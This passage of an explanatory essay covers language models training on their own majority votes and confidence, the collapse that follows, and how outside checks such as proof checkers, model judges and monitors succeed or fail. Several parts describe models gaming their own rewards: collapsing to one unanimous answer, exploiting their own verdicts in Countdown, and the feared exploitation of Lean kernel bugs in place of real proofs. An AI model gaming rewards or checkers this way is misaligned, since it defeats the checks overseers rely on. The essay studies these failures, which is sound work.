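| MATH-500, mixed mathematics problems | 46.7 percent | 83.4 percent |
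| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1 percent | 27.7 percent |

After training, a smaller model's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. Accuracy could never exceed that of the first vote if each question were separate, as in the worked case. What a model learns from one question evidently affects its answers to others, so later votes can overturn earlier ones.

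He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all its initial majority answers were wrong. The model became increasingly certain of wrong answers to those problems, yet it improved on two mathematics competitions that weren't part of the training.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially gave the right label for only 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. When the label is wrong, an answer gets the wrong reward only if it matches that label or is right. All other answers are wrong and correctly get no reward. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up just 16.6 percent of the total.

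This explains why wrong labels do less damage than one might expect, but not how the model learns the right answer to a mislabeled question. Only a wrong answer earns a reward on that question, so any improvement has to come from training on the other questions.

Some of the improvement may also come from better presentation rather than better mathematics. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when models were rewarded for confidence, the early gains came mainly from following instructions better, with only a small gain in reasoning. Something similar may have happened in the voting experiments. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a small model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to about 600, while its accuracy rose from 26 to 71 percent. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose from 22 to only 39 percent.

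### From improvement to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on its own votes for longer. On two collections of problems, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On a third, harder collection, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

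A model that always answers 1 earns the highest possible reward, because its votes are unanimous and every answer matches the label those votes produce. The reward measures agreement. At first a model can increase agreement by solving more problems, but giving one answer to everything is easier. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training, before this collapse, but those labels are outside input.

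He et al. compared voting with four rewards based only on the model's confidence. With all five, the models improved at first and later got worse, but they failed in different ways.

| Reward | What happened with continued training |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Slow decline |
| Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| High probability for the whole response | Very short answers |
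| Low average uncertainty, measured in two ways | Repetitive text |

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a shorter response usually scores higher. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can raise the average by repeating phrases it can easily predict. He et al. adjusted the training settings extensively, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

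Rewarding a model for confidence mostly reinforced the answers it already gave. When He and colleagues trained a model this way on 25 problems, one at a time, its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

In *No Free Lunch*, most base models stopped improving after about 20 training steps, and some models finished less accurate than they started. Instruction-tuned models improved little. As training continued, the models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, so rewarding confidence may also remove a model's habit of checking its work. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites further reports of early gains followed by decline.

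### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The number of training problems strongly affects whether a model collapses. In He and colleagues' tests, a model that trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while one that trained on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. Training on the test questions themselves, as Zuo and colleagues did, is relatively safe because it usually involves few questions.

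The paper also proposes using the time before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with correct answers. Across seven models, a later collapse correlated with a larger gain. The paper says this measure needs no labels, but it defines collapse as the step at which fewer than 1 percent of rewards are accurate, and checking that requires the correct answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes it harder for a model to satisfy its own reward. Different views of the data supervise one another, and the reward comes from a source other than the current version of the model. This reduces collapse but is less likely to remove a false belief that the model holds however the question is worded.

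Another option is to encourage the learner to explore a wider variety of answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse a simplified model in which one force rewards agreement and another, of strength c, pulls all answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, training concentrates on the initial leader if c is below 0.1 and makes all answers equally likely if c is above 0.28. Between those values, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

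Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration of this kind never changes how the answers rank. In the worked case, it could keep the right answer from disappearing but could not rank it above the wrong one. In a related experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but a single answer was less likely to be right than with ordinary voting. The extra variety is useful if something else can pick out the right answer.

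Some models can improve by training on their own judgments when solutions are easy to check. In a study by He and colleagues, a model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions, judged each one, and trained on its own verdicts. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had started to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered and the solutions kept improving. An instruction-trained model's accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. The model received no outside verdicts, but each puzzle contained everything needed to check a solution.

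### Training on the model's own text

Models can also train on text written by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described the danger of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a passage about jackrabbits.

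Model collapse begins with ordinary sampling. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand items in the original data, a sample of 1,000 items will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase, and then no later generation can learn it. Rare material disappears first, and each generation is less varied than the one before.

Common material can also drift. Suppose a program estimates people's average height from 100 measurements that vary by about 10 cm, so its typical error is 1 cm. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, and a second program learns only from those. The second program inherits the first one's error and adds another. After k generations, the typical error is √k cm. Sampling errors normally average out, but here each program's error becomes part of the next program's data.

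Keeping the old data prevents this. If every program trains on the real measurements and all the artificial ones so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k, so its error shifts the estimate 1/k as much as it would if the program trained on that batch alone.

| Generation | Typical error if each batch replaces the last | Typical error if all data remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
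| 10 | 3.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 10,000 | 100 cm | 1.3 cm |

The last column never exceeds 1.3 cm because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, as in Dawid's proof. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proved a similar limit for linear regression and found that keeping the data also prevented collapse in language models. But keeping the real data only stops later generations from drifting away from it. If the original tape measure was off by 2 cm, every generation will inherit that error.

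Filtering generated data is another way to avoid collapse, and *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that even an imperfect verifier can be enough. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 87 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the next model matches that proportion and its answers go through the same filter, the figure rises to 97 percent.

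The verifier's systematic errors can still spread. If it accepts 95 percent of the answers that contain a particular mistake but only 90 percent of right answers, the odds of the mistake rise by about 6 percent per round and are about 15 times as high after 50 rounds. A majority vote is an extreme case because it accepts every copy of the most common answer and rejects everything else.

### Learning how far to trust experience

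If a learner could tell which of its experiences were misleading, it could give them less weight. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose that it can judge this from the way its own training behaves. Their method runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Over the last 50 updates, it records how much the learner's choices shift, how consistently the learner prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates.
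2. Every 1,000 steps, it sorts experiences into a stable and an unstable group on the basis of these records.
3. It gives each experience a trust weight w between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the experience belongs to the stable group.
4. It multiplies the experience's effect on learning by w.

Nobody tells the learner which rewards are false. In a test on a simulated running robot with 30 percent of its rewards replaced by random values, the method raised the average score from 805 to 854 and the worst case from 383 to 634. With five runs per method and a spread of more than 100 points between runs, the difference in averages could easily be chance. When rewards were replaced only in certain situations, the method raised the average much more, from 1,054 to 1,914.

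Random replacements are a fairly mild test, because the remaining 70 percent of rewards still favour the right behaviour on average. The researchers also reversed every reward during the first 30 percent of training. Trust was low then and rose after the true rewards returned. However, a learner's behaviour is often unsettled early in training whatever its rewards. The experiment also doesn't show what would have happened if the reversal had continued.

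The researchers also looked for signs that a classifier had been trained on false labels early on. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The classifier eventually reached about 98 percent accuracy, but its uncertainty, which had dropped during the false phase, stayed low. The researchers interpret this as lasting damage that can't be seen in the accuracy. A simpler explanation is that an accurate classifier ought to be fairly certain. The level of uncertainty distinguished false-phase steps from later ones 81 percent of the time, but uncertainty normally falls during training, so it might separate early steps from late ones even if all the labels were correct. In this part of the study, the researchers only diagnosed the problem and did not try to correct it.

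The method assumes that misleading experience disturbs learning in a way that reliable experience doesn't, but a consistent falsehood may not cause such a disturbance. For example, one robot might be meant to run forwards and receive true rewards, while another is meant to run backwards but receives reversed rewards. Both get the same rewards for the same actions, so their training is identical and any trust score based on it must be the same for both. The researchers acknowledge that internal signals may contain no usable information about reliability when someone deceives the learner adaptively, but the robot example shows that a fixed error can have the same effect without a deceiver.

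## What do outside checks add, and when do they fail?

When a robot is trained on reversed rewards, nothing in its training shows that it is running the wrong way, but anyone watching can see it, because the observer judges by where the robot goes and isn't affected by the false rewards. An outside check is useful when, like this one, its result depends on the truth and doesn't repeat the learner's error.

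### How shared errors limit a check

Suppose a learner is wrong on 10 percent of items and a checker misses 20 percent of errors, with every error equally likely to be missed. If the checker raises no false alarms and someone corrects every error it reports, 2 percent of all items stay wrong.

Now suppose the checker shares half of the learner's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same textbook. It never reports those errors, which affect 5 percent of items. It also misses 20 percent of the other errors, which affect another 1 percent of items, so 6 percent of items stay wrong. The table shows what happens with more checkers if they all share the same half of the errors.

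| Checkers | Items still wrong if misses are independent | Items still wrong if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 | 0.4 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 3 | 0.08 percent | 5.04 percent |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

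p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) points out that multiplying two checkers' error rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their errors are independent. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both accept 0.5 percent of them when their errors are uncorrelated, and about 2.5 percent when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. The worst case is 5 percent, when the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the better one does.

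### Checks that follow fixed rules

Kinds of check differ in what decides the verdict, and therefore in how they can come to share a learner's error.

| Check | What decides the verdict | How it can share the learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The moves played | A programmer coded a rule wrongly |
| Tests of a program | Its output on chosen inputs | Whoever wrote the tests misread the task in the same way |
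| Proof checker | Rules of logic | The formal statement doesn't say what people meant |
| Experiment | What happens in the world | The instrument has the same bias as the training data |
| Person | Knowledge and attention | The person relied on the same faulty source |
| Another language model | Its training | It learned the same mistake |

Tests are exact, but only for the cases they cover. Suppose a program that should sort lists also deletes repeated items. It will pass every test that uses lists without repeats. If one model writes both the program and the tests, whatever caused the bug may also cause the model to leave lists with repeats out of the tests.

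Proof checkers don't depend on sampled cases, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much they can add. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day.

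Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier steps. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written by other programmers, accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas. The people checking the proof used an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

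### What a proof checker doesn't check

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The post's two-line Lean version looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

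People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a, b and c to be equal, the theorem would reduce to the claim that 2aⁿ never equals aⁿ, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had dealt with this risk beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. This happened the year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to fit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the wording, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement.

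Other results depend on definitions that few people have examined. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily assume that the main theorem had been proved in all 290 cases.

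### Do different models make different mistakes?

Most tasks have no exact checker, so people often use one language model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether more than 350 models make different mistakes. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

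Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but another good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

When one model judges another's work, errors they share distort the results, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

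Larger panels help less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 percent of the time.

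Human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions. But the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

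If every model is wrong about a question, no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happens with 67 models. On open-ended mathematics and programming tasks, the models all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs of models would predict. They almost never all failed on multiple-choice science questions, but they sometimes all failed on the same questions without the options. With so many models and so few options, at least one model will probably pick the right answer by luck.

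Choosing a checker from a different family of models did little to reduce shared errors in a test of 15 open models by Gorbett and colleagues. They used two methods of reading a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With the first method, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent instead of 9.8. With the second method, that share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent instead of 8.4. The benefit is small because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and a partner from another family may make more errors of its own. A company choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its family.

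Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that two models share some errors. They ask both models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check cannot distinguish this from agreement on the true one. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Like the methods that estimate accuracy from agreement between classifiers, this one misses shared errors that are consistent with each other.

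### Programs that don't notice their own failures

A system can also miss failures that a very simple outside check would catch. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied AI agents that write programs to carry out a task. Each agent runs its program, studies the failures and revises the code over many rounds. The finished program then runs without a language model monitoring it. It still receives new observations, but it gets no feedback on whether it is succeeding.

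The researchers tested programs for five tasks: three computer games, adding and removing servers as demand changes, and compiling daily reports from other applications in a test suite called AppWorld. In some program formats, the instructions told the agent to write down the assumptions behind its rules, each with a check that would run at every step. A check counted as broken once observations had contradicted it at least three times and more often than they had confirmed it.

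The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did, but kept the task possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score, and a failure as missed if the checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of ten runs. They compared the program's own checks with two outside monitors. One was a rule that raised an alarm when the number of successes in a run fell below half its usual level. The other was a general monitor that learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs. The table shows the share of failures that each missed, for programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

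| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Rule on successes | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52 percent | 7 percent | 5 percent |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55 percent | 9 percent | 18 percent |
| Managing servers | 25 | 64 percent | 8 percent | 0 percent |
| AppWorld reports | 28 | 89 percent | Not available | 61 percent |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0 percent | 25 percent | 0 percent |

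In the video game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm even though rescues fell to zero.

The general monitor reacts to any change, whether or not it harms the program. In the two arcade games, the server task and AppWorld, it raised an alarm in 40 to 69 percent of the cases where a Codex program still worked well after a change. In Craftax it raised an alarm on 68 percent of the days when nothing had changed, which makes it useless there. The rule on successes was more selective, but it needs feedback on whether the program succeeded, and an AppWorld program gets none on whether its report is correct.

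The agents could usually repair the unreported failures. When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. These figures include programs without checks. The repaired Seaquest programs recovered from 5 percent to 81 percent of their original performance. Some weaker models seldom made such repairs in the server task.

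The researchers measured the effect of the missed alarms by replaying ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Without any call for repair, a failing program achieved 35 percent of its normal total. This rose to 46 percent when the program's own checks decided when to call the repair agent, and to 81 percent when the general monitor decided. If the program's own checks still made that decision, an agent that always made perfect repairs would have added only 1 percentage point.

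### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The researchers then added a paragraph to the instructions telling the agent that only a broken check would call it back. New programs by Codex missed 6 percent of failures in Seaquest, down from 69 percent, and none in AppWorld, down from 95 percent. Cao and colleagues had predicted that the misses would persist. Three open models didn't benefit as Codex did and still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures in AppWorld.

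In Seaquest, all 16 new Codex programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which none of the programs written under the ordinary instructions had done. Without that check, they would have missed 70 percent. In AppWorld, the new programs requested the same information in more than one way and compared the answers. The agent thought of this cross-check, the kind that Roxanne's fuel gauge lacked, without being shown a failure.

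These results count strongly against the claim that self-monitoring is impossible. The signs of failure were in the program's records, and a capable agent wrote checks that found them once it knew why they mattered. The ordinary improvement process had given the agent no reason to write such checks, because the process kept whichever version scored best and never tested whether a version would notice a failure. Adding checks on 32 randomly chosen statistics to the Seaquest programs also reduced misses from 52 to 4 percent. But more checking isn't always better. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors caught every failure but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of ordinary runs.

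All these checks need new observations, which are outside input, and they can catch an error only if it makes a difference in those observations. A check on the number of rescues would have passed if a faulty counter had kept reporting rescues after they stopped. The evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the larger set of Seaquest programs, and the researchers can be confident only for AppWorld that ordinary checks usually miss more than half of the failures.

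### Evidence aimed at the error

Once someone suspects a particular error, the choice of evidence matters more than the amount. In *Stable but Wrong*, ten true measurements at random places never corrected the learner's ranking of regions A and B, while a few near B usually did. A single measurement at the exact centre of B was enough in all 19 runs. When Zhang and colleagues added the same kinds of measurement to the twin landscapes, where the learner's ranking was correct, none overturned it.

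They ran a similar experiment on the image classifier that had learned to associate a faint square with cars. Adding the square to pictures of other objects changed this classifier's answer 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for a classifier trained on ordinary pictures. They then trained the first classifier further on ordinary cars and on other objects that carried the square but had their true labels. This reduced the rate of changed answers to about 10 percent and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3 to 80.5 percent. Training on the same pictures without the square reduced the rate only to about 25 percent, although the labels were just as correct.

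Random statistics caught most failures in Seaquest, but random measurements failed in the landscape. This is probably because a change to a game affects many things at once, so it shows up in almost any broad set of statistics. The error in the landscape was in one narrow region, which ten random points would probably miss. Zhang and colleagues stress that their experiments offer no general method for finding unknown errors.

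### Correct feedback that goes unused

Even a correct check can achieve little if the learner doesn't act on it properly. *Feedback Friction* tested models under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered a question, and a second model that had the correct answer explained any mistake without revealing that answer. The first model tried again until it was right, up to ten times.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points short of that target on difficult competition mathematics, and 3 to 8 points short on graduate-level science questions. Better explanations helped. On the competition problems, one Llama model reached 73.3 percent accuracy with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

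The researchers sorted the errors that remained after ten rounds of feedback for two versions of Claude 3.7 on four sets of questions. In 63 to 100 percent of cases, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not use it. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option already shown to be wrong. Making a model discard its earlier answers improved the results, but errors remained. The researchers found no sign that high confidence, familiar subject matter or longer chains of reasoning caused the problem, and different models kept failing on different questions.

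These models date from 2024 and 2025. Codex did much better at repairing its programs in late 2026, but it could run each revision and see the result, so the studies measure slightly different abilities.

Feedback must also refer to the learner's current work. Gao and colleagues gave a model correct programs to revise. The model broke 4 of 135 when given accurate test results for the current program and 34 when given results from an earlier, faulty version, sometimes by bringing back the old bug. Outdated results are a further risk when a model keeps editing a program that already works.

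### Who checks the checker?

Any check can be wrong, which suggests that it needs a check of its own, and so on without end. This is the practical form of what philosophers call epistemic circularity. The problem became pressing for the proof checker Lean in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding software bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. People worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked.

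Lean's developers responded partly by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which also assumes that set theory is consistent. So trusting con-leche still means trusting an older program and an assumption that mathematicians already make. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also make it go wrong.

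The developers therefore also made a version in another programming language, Rust. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both compilers, so a false proof that one version accepts because of a compiler bug should fail in the other. Independent checkers also mattered because the same model, Claude, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote con-leche. The official kernel and several checkers by other programmers also accepted the proof.

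Checks don't have to be infallible if they fail for different reasons, and this is the best reply to the regress. For the learner that errs on 10 percent of items, a checker that shares half its errors and catches the rest leaves 5 percent of items wrong. A much cruder checker that misses 40 percent of errors, independently of the learner, leaves 4 percent wrong. A second checker like it, independent of both, reduces this to 1.6 percent, and neither crude checker needs a perfect one to certify it.

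This reply requires some reason to believe that the checks are independent. For two compilers, the reason is that different people wrote them in different ways. The measurements of shared errors show that having different makers is a much weaker reason to believe two language models are independent. The surest way to find out how often two models fail together is to test them on questions with known answers, though the results may not hold for other kinds of questions.
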